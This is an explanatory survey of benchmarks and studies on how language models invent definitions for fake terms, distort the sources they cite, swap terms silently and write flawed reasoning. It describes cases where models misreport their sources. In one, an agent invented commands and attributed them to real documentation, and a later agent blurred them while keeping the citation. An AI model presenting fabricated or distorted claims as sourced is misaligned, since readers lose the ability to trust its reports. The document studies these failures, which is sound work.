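| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
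| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of the terms but explained 42%. Even if it explained every term it accepted, for at least 35% of the terms it gave a meaning in one session but did not accept their existence in another. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when it rejected its own false justifications about prime numbers in a separate session. The models can often recognise that something is wrong, but the question about meaning doesn't prompt them to check, so the error is not simply ignorance.

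Jung and Gonen suggest that the form of the answer also matters. A date or place leaves few options, while many different sentences could pass for a definition. Models hallucinated more on questions about uses, origins and related concepts, which are similarly open, than on questions about dates and places.

More natural-looking terms also produced more hallucinations. Jung and Gonen counted how often seven open models hallucinated on each term across the four basic questions. The count rose with the probability that a language model assigned to the term's wording, and with the term's similarity to the real term it was based on. The correlations were weak, at about 0.2, but positive in all seven models. This pattern is consistent with models composing definitions from familiar parts.

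In all these tests, the user supplies the term. No user supplied "source-arrest interval" in the Broad Street paragraph, and the benchmark doesn't estimate how often models invent terms unprompted. But once a term appears in a text, each later sentence that uses it presupposes that it exists, much as the test questions about a term's meaning do.

### Larger, specialised and reasoning models

Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination generally declined up to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. On the locations of invented entities, the largest model had a hallucination rate of 43%, compared with 33% for the smallest, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.3 70B explained about twice as many invented terms as Llama 3.1 8B, but these are different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

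Training on a specialist field had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. Another medical model, BioMistral, did worse than its general counterpart, at 76% against 67%. The gap was wider in law, where the specialised model SaulLM hallucinated on 90% of questions and the general Mistral model on 64%.

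Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were good at existence questions and poor at the others. However, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 differ from the non-reasoning models in many other ways, so these results may not be due to reasoning. Within GPT-OSS, moving from low to medium reasoning reduced the rate for questions about meaning from 55% to 41%, but at the medium setting the model finished only 80% of those answers before it ran out of tokens, and only a quarter of its answers to questions about place. The unfinished answers might have changed the result.

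*One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison on a related problem. It gave models published grading schemes that left some cases without a grade, and recorded whether they reported the gap or silently filled it. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next silently filled gaps less often with reasoning switched on. Under one version of the instructions, this became less frequent on 23 of 40 items and more frequent on one. Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved with reasoning but still silently filled most of the gaps. Reasoning can clearly make a model more likely to notice a defect in what it is given, but it is less certain whether this holds for invented terms.

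### Questions that make no sense

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, tests a wider range of false premises. Its 100 questions cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and use 13 techniques for constructing nonsense, one of which is a plausible framework that doesn't exist. Three model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sort each answer into clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. They agree about 80% of the time. Arena, a website that ranks AI models, reports rates of clear pushback between 2% and 91% across 88 model configurations. The highest for five developers are:

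| Developer | Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 multi-agent beta | 67% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |

These scores predate the models of autumn 2026, but they show that progress was uneven. Anthropic's results rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then 91%. Google's fell from 48% for Gemini 3 Pro to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May 2026, Gostev, who publishes the benchmark on GitHub as petergpt, added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which pushed back clearly on 34 questions.

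Larger models tended to score higher, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%. Several model families scored lower with reasoning turned on. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they put the extra effort into answering the problem rather than questioning it. It concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and the gap between Anthropic's models and the rest is good evidence for that.

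Differences in detection may explain only part of the gap. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* argues that the benchmark rewards a blunt refusal to engage, and so mixes the ability to spot nonsense with a style of reply. GPT-5.5, for example, gave 34 clear rejections and 39 answers that raised some objection but still worked with the premise. It clearly rejected about a third of the nonsense, but noticed something wrong in nearly three quarters. The stricter count is often more useful to a reader, because an objection in the third paragraph is easy to miss, but it is a poor measure of what the model can recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both the top scorer and one of the three judges, though averaging the judges' scores limits any favouritism.

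### Rare terms that are real

Jung and Gonen argue that invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" can stand in for the obscure but real terms that many users ask about. They compared invented items with real ones that were either rare (found at most 15 times in Dolma) or common (found at least 500 times). Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item, abstention rates for invented items had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare items and 0.31 with those for common items.

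The ways in which models abstained were similar too. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five kinds, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting a typing error or asking for context. They then measured the distance between two sets of proportions p and q with

TVD(p, q) = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

which is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The median distance was 0.09 between invented and rare items, and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

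So models treat a rare real term much as they treat an invented one. They may still define rare terms wrongly less often, because a definition of a rare term can be correct, while any definition of an invented term is false. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Qwen models abstained most on invented items, but they also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so part of their good record comes from saying "I don't know" more readily in general.

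### Wrong meanings and silent swaps

Most of this evidence concerns terms that do not exist. A model can also define a real term wrongly, as when a system expanded the BVI in "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem", or replace the term with another one without saying so and define that one correctly.

| What the model does | Example | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Defines a term that does not exist | "Source-arrest interval" | A thorough search that finds nothing, which still isn't proof |
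| Gives a real term the wrong meaning | BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" | A reliable definition from the right field |
| Swaps the term for another | A question about "deathinducing excitation", answered with the death-inducing signaling complex | A comparison of the answer with the question |

Wrong definitions of real terms take readers the most work to check, because the terms appear in searches and look established. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel counted such errors in answers to their control questions, which contained only real terms. In 22% of its answers, GPT-3.5 either denied that a real term existed or used it in a sense that did not fit its Wikipedia article. This figure combines both errors, so the share of wrong definitions alone was lower.

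Silent swaps are hard to count. The signaling complex in the table is real, and everything the answer says about it may be true, so a user who asked about something else is likely to miss the change. Jung and Gonen looked for swaps among responses that their judge had counted as hallucinations. In 3,656 of them, the term from the question never appeared word for word. Half of these contained a form that differed from the original by only a few letters, and 327 used a form that does occur in Dolma. They inspected 97 of the 327. In 54, the model had only tidied the spelling, for example by changing "constantflow element" to "constant flow element", and in 29 it had switched to a different concept. The rest were unclear.

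That count leaves out swaps between terms with dissimilar spellings, because a search for those mostly returned extraction errors and answers where the change was explicit ("you might be referring to…"). The real frequency of swaps is therefore unknown. Harmless spelling corrections barely affect the main results, since counting all 327 responses as abstentions would lower the overall hallucination rate by less than half a percentage point.

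Answers that abstain can also contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining responses and found that 23 also made specific claims about related things. In 11 of the 23, at least one such claim was false or concerned something that doesn't exist. Asked about the "Delta Air train crash", an invented accident, Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that no such event seemed to be on record. It then made up a 2017 incident in which a derailment near Atlanta's airport had grounded a Delta plane. The benchmark counts this answer as a success. The sample is small, but about one in six of the abstaining answers contained such an error, so the published hallucination rates are too low as a measure of false content. Readers may also be less suspicious of a false claim when the first sentence is honest.

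### Right definition, wrong use

A text can define a term correctly and still misuse it later. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o clearly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that it didn't.

They name this failure after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Their argument starts with why exams work for people. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong, and in the same way. Human misunderstandings are few and regular enough that a handful of well-chosen questions can rule them out. Formally, let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F the set of interpretations that people might hold.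 A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

any f in F that agrees with f* on every question in S is equal to f*

and no smaller set would do. If a model's interpretation lies outside F, it can answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. A good definition is then weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

To test this, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, produce its own and edit others. The models failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% of the time when editing them. They misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given. The reported rate for classification is 0.55, but it is scaled so that 1 means guessing, which gets half of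 such questions wrong.

For some models, the trouble was inconsistency rather than a slightly wrong but stable idea of the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues had models generate an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate session, classify what they had generated. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 2%.

One definition is arguably too little to establish understanding, even in a student. The researchers simulated a stricter test that also required several correct classifications, and performance on further questions improved only modestly. They are less convincing when they argue that the tasks were not too hard, because they rely on examples of mistakes that a knowledgeable person would not make rather than on measured human scores. All the models they tested are now old.

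Newer results suggest that the gap persists but depends heavily on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models that correctly identify what a character in a story knows can then predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, accuracy fell by 21 to 72 percentage points from the first step to the second. On another, the difference was at most 8.5 points, and in one case accuracy was slightly higher on the second step.

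In a long text, a term's definition and its use may be pages apart. A reader who checks the definition against a textbook will find it correct and is then likely to trust the passages that depend on it.

### Where search helps and where it does not

Current chatbots search the web, which may make them less likely to explain terms that don't exist. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps the commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude to abstain, probably because there are no matching pages, but they did not measure how often. They did run Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search on 2,260 invented items, and it reported that 4.6% existed, perhaps correctly in some cases. This tested only whether the model could tell if an item exists, the question models already handle best, so it can't show how often a model with search would still explain an invented term.

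They also describe three situations in which search falls short:

- A rare term may return a few pages, after which the model still describes it badly because it learned so little about it in training.
- In languages other than English, a search may find too little about real concepts, so the model wrongly abstains.
- Some organisations cannot let a model search the web, for reasons of privacy, safety or cost, and these include hospitals and national security agencies, where errors matter most.

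AI Overviews are built on a search engine, but in 2025 they still explained invented idioms, including the badger saying. Access to search results is of little use if the model explains a phrase even when it finds no results for it.

Made-up terms are also hard for human checkers to catch. Other documents can contradict a wrong birth date, but no source lists the terms that a field does not use, so a checker can only search for the term and fail to find it. Jung and Gonen searched 3.4 billion documents and still call the absence of a match a proxy for non-existence, since their collection ends in 2023 and a term might be newer or written differently. When they looked for variants with the same meaning, up to 6.9% of their sample had one in Dolma. Removing those items, or the ones that the web search had flagged, did not change their findings, so the benchmark is still reliable on average,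 but that does not help someone checking a single term.

Asking the model for the definition again is also a weak test, because a meaning composed from the same parts may come out the same each time, and such a stable answer has low semantic entropy. Searching for an invented term becomes less reliable once people publish texts that contain it, because the search will find those texts. Ravichander and colleagues had already found invented software packages in training data.

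The results on existence questions suggest that a reader can start with a simple check, asking a model in a new session, without the surrounding text, whether each unfamiliar term exists. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted about 6% of the invented terms when asked this way. The check will wrongly flag some rare real terms, which a specialist can then confirm, and it will miss every real term that the text defines wrongly.

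## Misleading paraphrase of real sources

To detect a misleading paraphrase, a reader has to open the source, locate the passage and compare its wording with the paraphrase. Confirming that the source exists isn't enough, because it does exist and usually covers the right topic. A thorough search can expose an invented term, and a database lookup will catch a wholly fabricated reference, because in both cases there is nothing to find.

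### How a restatement changes its source

In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gathered misleading citations from published papers while building VeriCite, a dataset for testing whether language models can check citations. Four of the examples below come from those papers. The Twitter example is an illustration from the study's list of categories.

| Change | What the source reports | How the citing text restates it |
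|---|---|---|
| Widened scope | Sentiment analysis on Twitter faces certain difficulties | Sentiment analysis on all social media faces them |
| Narrowed scope | Diabetic retinopathy is the leading cause of blindness in working-age adults | Diabetic macular oedema, a complication of retinopathy, is one of the leading causes |
| Reversed direction | The guts of certain mice expressed the protein hACE2, most abundantly in the colon | The study did not observe hACE2 in the mice's guts |
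| Partial support | Body-mass index affects the risk of heart disease and stroke | High body-mass index raises the risk of heart disease, stroke, diabetes and cancer |
| Description turned into recommendation | Published studies used between 1 and 96 focus groups, with a median of 5 | Recent studies recommend three focus groups |

Dropping a qualifier such as "may" or "in some cases" also widens a claim. A text can mislead by reordering true statements without altering any of them.

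The focus-group error was common. The researchers who counted the groups later wrote that they had never recommended a sample size. They checked 205 articles that referred to their study and found that 50.7% presented its descriptive findings as a norm.

One citation can also contain two errors. A paper on HIV treatment reported that 32% of patients were lost to follow-up before treatment. Its source gave 23%, and that figure combined loss to follow-up with early deaths. If someone corrected only the number, the sentence would still be wrong about what it measured.

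### How often people misquote

People made these errors long before language models did. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations against their sources. A "quotation" here is any claim that a text attributes to a source, even in different words. The review estimated that 16.9% of the quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

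About half of the errors, affecting 8.0% of quotations, were major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. In one case, a text stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but its sources never mentioned the condition. Another 7.8% of quotations had minor errors, such as "42 patients" for 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error total also includes some citations of a review instead of the original study.

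*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated a total error rate of 25.4%. The newer review's figure is lower because it corrects for the many studies that count references rather than quotations, although papers often cite the same reference several times. The same correction lowers the estimate from the older studies to 17.0%. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s.

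A reader of medical papers can expect roughly one attributed claim in six to be wrong in some way, and one in twelve to be seriously wrong. Results vary widely between studies, though, and a new study could plausibly find any error rate from 5% to 46%.

### Summaries of scientific papers

Summaries are a simple test of paraphrase because the prompt contains the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three kinds of broadening:

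- **Generic claims:** "most patients in the trial improved" becomes "the drug improves symptoms".
- **Present tense:** a result about the people in a study becomes a statement about people in general.
- **Recommendations:** a finding that patients benefit from a therapy becomes advice to recommend it.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this sort, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies, 80 of the summaries contained one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo also did worse with that instruction. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

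Models differed widely. Broad conclusions were 69 to 73 percentage points more common in Llama 3.3 70B's summaries than in the original abstracts, depending on the prompt. For Claude models, the difference ranged from -1 to 20 percentage points and was not statistically significant for any of them.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for physicians. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that 4.85 times as many summaries contained one. ChatGPT-4o's rise from 20 to 65 in a hundred, for example, multiplies the number by 3.25 but the odds by 7.4. The comparison covered only GPT-4 models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had done best on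 abstracts.

The measure is strict, since writers often summarise findings in the present tense and some broad conclusions are justified. But the most frequent change was from a quantified claim to a generic one, which removes information that readers need. The last tests took place in March 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

### Answers that cite web pages

Answering from web search adds another difficulty, because the model has to choose its sources as well as restate them. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 11,200 questions. The questions were post titles from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. The researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could and had GPT-4o mini compare 761,495 cited passages with those pages on a five-level scale.

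| Level | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| 5: Supported | The page contains the claim and agrees with it | 61.2% |
| 4: Amplified | The claim is more certain, broader or more general than on the page | 7.1% |
| 3: Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| 2: Misattributed | The claim comes from a side issue, or from a context the page doesn't address | 6.1% |
| 1: Fabricated | The page does not contain the claim | 24.5% |

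The headline failure rate of 30.6% counts only the two lowest levels. Seo and colleagues leave out amplified and contradicted citations because the page contains those claims in some form. But these are the clearest cases of misleading paraphrase, and they make up another 8.2%, or about 63,000 citations. They are also easy to miss, since a reader who skims the page will find what looks like the same claim.

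On this scale, a "fabricated" claim is one that the cited source doesn't contain, even if the claim is true. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly described the layers of an image-recognition network but cited a tutorial that doesn't give those details. The label can also be wrong. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Seo and colleagues call the figure fabricated because it does not appear there. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, a death rate of 0.63%, which means about 99.4% survived.

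It is unclear how many other valid inferences the model judge put in the lowest level. Its labels agreed closely with the majority label from three annotators on 200 examples (κ = 0.86), but the annotators used the same definitions. The judge was also instructed to prefer "supported" when a difference was minor, so it may have given that label to some amplified claims.

The closest human equivalent to the 30.6% figure is the 8.0% rate of major errors in medical papers. The comparison is rough because the checkers used different definitions and most of the medical papers had passed peer review.

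Failure rates ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers extracted the passages. Anthropic's and Google's systems returned cited passages directly. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took two sentences around each citation marker, which could include a claim that the citation was not meant to support.

Comparisons within one company avoid this problem, and their results on reasoning are mixed. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on 18.0% of citations and its standard model on 34.1%. xAI's rates were 42.6% with reasoning and 40.5% without.

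Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on only 13.1% of citations, but its answers averaged 12.7 citations each, and 62.9% of answers contained at least one failure. If failures were independent, that share would be about 83%. The lower actual share suggests that failures cluster in some answers, although variation in the number of citations may explain part of the difference.

A faithful paraphrase can still rest on a poor source. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 accurately restated a fitness company's blog. Seo and colleagues scored faithfulness and the suitability of sources separately, and the two Claude models were the most faithful but among the worst on suitability.

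### Long research reports

Deep research agents are programs in which a model runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as such agents on questions from a set of 130. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Selected results show how far the scores for support fall below those for working links and relevance.

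| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and sees pages on the right topic therefore learns little about whether the report restates them correctly. But the last column covers more than distortion, because a claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain. The program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so some failures may be sentences that the citation was never meant to support.

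When models could search more, their sources supported a smaller share of their claims. When Onweller and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 at most two tool calls (searches and similar actions), the pages it cited supported 78.6% of its claims. That share fell to 45.9% with a limit of ten calls and 16.7% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% with a limit of two to 57.9% with a limit of 150. Links kept working and pages stayed relevant throughout.

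They attribute the lower score to the models having more trouble combining facts correctly as sources accumulate. More searching may also have led to longer passages with more uncited sentences before each citation, which would lower the score too. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

### Where the distortion enters

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Each agent paraphrases the text it receives, so a claim may be reworded several times before anyone reads it.

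Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source systems on 20 questions. Their method compares each sentence with the material that the agent received, not with the original web page. GPT-5 mini looks for passages in that material that fully support the sentence, and if it finds none, the sentence counts as a hallucination. If there is support, the method looks for three citation errors:

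- The agent relied on material that had no citation.
- The agent had cited material but left out the citation.
- The agent's citations do not cover everything the sentence uses.

On 50 sentences, the method chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

Agents were most reliable when they condensed one document at a time. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of snippets taken from single pages had errors. The rate was 62.0% for sentences in search summaries that merged several pages, and 70.8% for the researcher's notes. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of sentences in single-page summaries had errors. Merging sources seems much riskier than shortening them, although the agents also ran on different models and the study did not test the two factors separately.

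In the trace, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the orchestrator, even though only 30.9% of the orchestrator's sampled sentences had errors. Most of the errors in the final reports were missing or incomplete citations, and about 31% were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which used a small model for every agent, 95% were hallucinations.

The method works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent whose sentence fails, so these shares do not show that most distortions begin with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator drops a citation from a claim that the researcher had already distorted, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and never reaches the earlier one.

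An early distortion can also become harder to see as it passes from one step to the next. In one case, an AI-Q researcher invented a procedure, with commands, for scheduling changes in a computer cluster's size and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator turned this into a vague statement about "scheduled bounds" and "managed capabilities" and kept the citation. Its statement matched the researcher's notes, so someone checking only that step would find nothing wrong. The paraphrase also left out the invented commands, which a knowledgeable reader would most easily have recognised as false.

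Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Each change raised the share of claims supported by their cited sources from 64.5% to about 70%, but that gain is uncertain because the standard errors are three to four points. The share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction.

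### Whether models can recognise a distorted citation

VeriCite is a dataset for testing how well citations are checked against their sources. It contains 1,453 citations, each paired with a passage from the cited paper. Some came from an existing dataset of correct and distorted citations, and two researchers sorted these into VeriCite's categories. For the rest, annotators started with questions and answers about papers on language processing. They turned each answer into a correct citation, introduced a particular error, smoothed the wording and wrote an explanation of what was wrong.

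Liu, Zhou and colleagues then gave eight models the citing sentence, the passage and the definitions of nine error categories, and asked them to choose one category or "correct". The scores below are the lowest and highest F1 among the eight models with thinking on, meaning they reasoned before answering.

| Category | What is wrong | Citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Nothing | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |
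| No evidence | The source contains nothing that supports the claim | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Entity error | A name, place or other detail differs | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Opposite | The claim reverses the finding | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Numeric error | An important number differs | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Over-generalisation | The claim is broader than the finding | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Over-specific | The claim is narrower than the finding | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
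| Tortured phrase | An odd phrase replaces a standard term | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
| Partial evidence | The source supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | The error fits no other category | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

Apart from the small "other" category, scores were generally lowest for over-generalisation, over-specificity and partial evidence, three common forms of misleading paraphrase. Thinking helped most models with the first two. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, went from 0.03 to 0.39 on over-generalisation and from 0.03 to 0.40 on over-specificity. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, scoring slightly worse overall with thinking.

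The average macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight, was 53.5% with thinking and 39.7% without. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues merged the nine kinds of error into one, leaving only "correct" and "incorrect", the reported average with thinking rose to 94.5%.

That second figure is probably too high. According to the paper, both scores come from the same predictions, so the F1 for "correct" should be the same in each. The highest F1 for "correct" is 0.86, so even with a perfect score for "incorrect", the average of the two could not exceed 93%. Each model's reported two-way score is above the limit calculated this way from its own F1 for "correct". The category scores fit the ten-way totals fairly well, so the two-way figure is more likely to be the mistake. If false alarms and missed errors were equally common, the models' average F1 of 0.82 for "correct" would imply a two-way score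 of about 86%.

Either figure would be a poor measure of how well a model detects subtle errors. Of the 949 incorrect citations, 431 had no support in the passage, and many of those would be obvious to a reader. Only 160 were over-general, over-specific or partly supported. A model that wrongly accepted all 160 but judged every other citation correctly would still score about 89% on the two-way task.

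The low category scores don't prove that models overlook these errors either, because classifying an error is harder than noticing it. A model that labels an over-generalisation as an entity error has still noticed a problem. The categories overlap even in the published examples. VeriCite puts the focus-group citation under "over-specific" because it has no category for recommendations, and it puts the eye-disease citation under "entity error", although that citation also narrows the claim. Two annotators who independently labelled samples from the two parts of the dataset agreed substantially but not completely (κ = 0.76 on 15 citations and 0.63 on 49).

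The test is also easier than checking a long text, because it supplies the right passage. A reader of a research report has to find that passage first, perhaps in a 30-page paper, and "partial evidence" is hard to establish without reading the whole paper. The distortions were deliberate, like the errors in Xu and colleagues' test, so they may be more obvious than natural ones.

Models sometimes failed because they silently corrected the text before judging it. One citation used "device learning" instead of the standard term "machine learning". Qwen-3.6-Plus treated this as a minor typo and accepted the citation. In another case, the source gave two totals that differed by 278, but the citing sentence gave the difference as 300. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated 278 and accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation.

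Many readers would agree with Claude about the rounding, and the dataset is arguably too strict there. A wrong technical term is more serious, because readers who don't know the field can't correct it themselves. If a model corrects the sentence as it reads, it judges the corrected version instead of the text the reader will see.

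## Reasoning that reads well and is wrong

Readers can check a paraphrase against its source, but a bad inference usually has no source because the model drew the conclusion itself. They have to work through the reasoning instead. The following paragraph is made up, but it contains a common mistake.

> The disease affects 1 in 1,000 people. The test has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning it detects 99% of people who are ill, and a false positive rate of only 1%. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 99% chance of being ill.

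Suppose 100,000 people take the test. About 100 of them are ill, and 99 of those test positive. Of the 99,900 healthy people, 1% also test positive, which adds 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 positive results come from people who are ill, or about 9%. As a formula:

P(ill | positive) = (0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The mistake is to confuse the chance that an ill person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. The two would be equal here if half of the people tested were ill. The mistake comes from ignoring the figure of 1 in 1,000, which appears two sentences earlier in the text.

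Someone who looked up the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false positive rate would find all three correct. To check the conclusion, they would usually have to do the calculation themselves, because reference works seldom list the answer for a particular disease and test.

### Forms of wrong reasoning

Confusing two probabilities is an invalid step. Arguments can also go wrong in ways that call for different checks.

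| Form | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | A set never contains both d and −d, so all its nonzero members have the same sign | The set {1, −2} fits the premise but not the conclusion |
| Missing step | After testing one value of x: "It follows that the formula holds for all x" | Nothing supports the other values |
| Wrong causal link | Cholera declined and the pump handle came off, so the removal ended the outbreak | Most of the decline came first |
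| Right answer, wrong steps | x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² | It equals (x − 1)²(x + 1) |
| Solution to a different problem | The user asks for a plan with exactly two warehouses, and the model finds the best plan with at most two | The model has changed the question |

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an invalid step in a solution to an International Mathematical Olympiad problem. Each part of the solution looks fine by itself, but a later part relies on a stronger statement than the one an earlier part proved.

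Missing steps are harder to judge, because every readable proof leaves something out. Writing "it follows" is harmless when a competent reader can fill the gap in a line or two, but it's an error when the gap contains most of the proof or when nobody can fill it.

The polynomial example is from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). The theorem is true, but its proof contains a false factorisation, which gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. If the factorisation were correct, it would refute the theorem. Anyone who checked only whether the theorem was true would accept this proof.

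### Checking each step

In step-level checking, a verifier, usually another language model, judges whether each step of a solution is correct and properly supported. The first bad step matters most because, according to *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), a single false assertion can make a whole proof unsound while the rest remains locally valid and the error doesn't show.

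ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) was an early test of how well verifiers can find the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to olympiad level. Most had a single short answer, and the solutions came from models that were weak or middling by later standards.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*, from 80 problems in recent olympiads and similar competitions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. The errors are the models' own, not inserted by researchers. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the solutions average about 2,000 tokens, roughly 2.7 times the length of ProcessBench's olympiad solutions.

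The experts marked 42% of the steps as wrong. That overstates the number of separate mistakes, because any step that relied on an earlier error also counted as wrong. But a reader needs the whole argument to be correct, and few of the arguments were. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

Pandit and colleagues scored 29 verifiers with a "balanced F1", which differs from the usual F1:

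balanced F1 = 2 × a × b ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the share of sound items that the verifier accepts, and b is the share of faulty items that it catches. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 50%.

| Verifier | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8% | 89.5% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 85.5% | 52.5% |
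| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6% | 83.7% | 60.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 73.4% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5% | 64.9% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 28.2% | 2.5% |

Weak verifiers failed because they approved nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B had scored 58% at finding the first error on ProcessBench, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3%. The Qwen model is a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps. Pandit and colleagues explain that such models estimate whether a step could still lead to the correct final answer, not whether the step is correct.

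Longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's score for judging each step from 61.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6% at its highest. Taking a majority vote over many quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. This is probably because the quick judgements tend to miss the same errors, so voting doesn't correct them.

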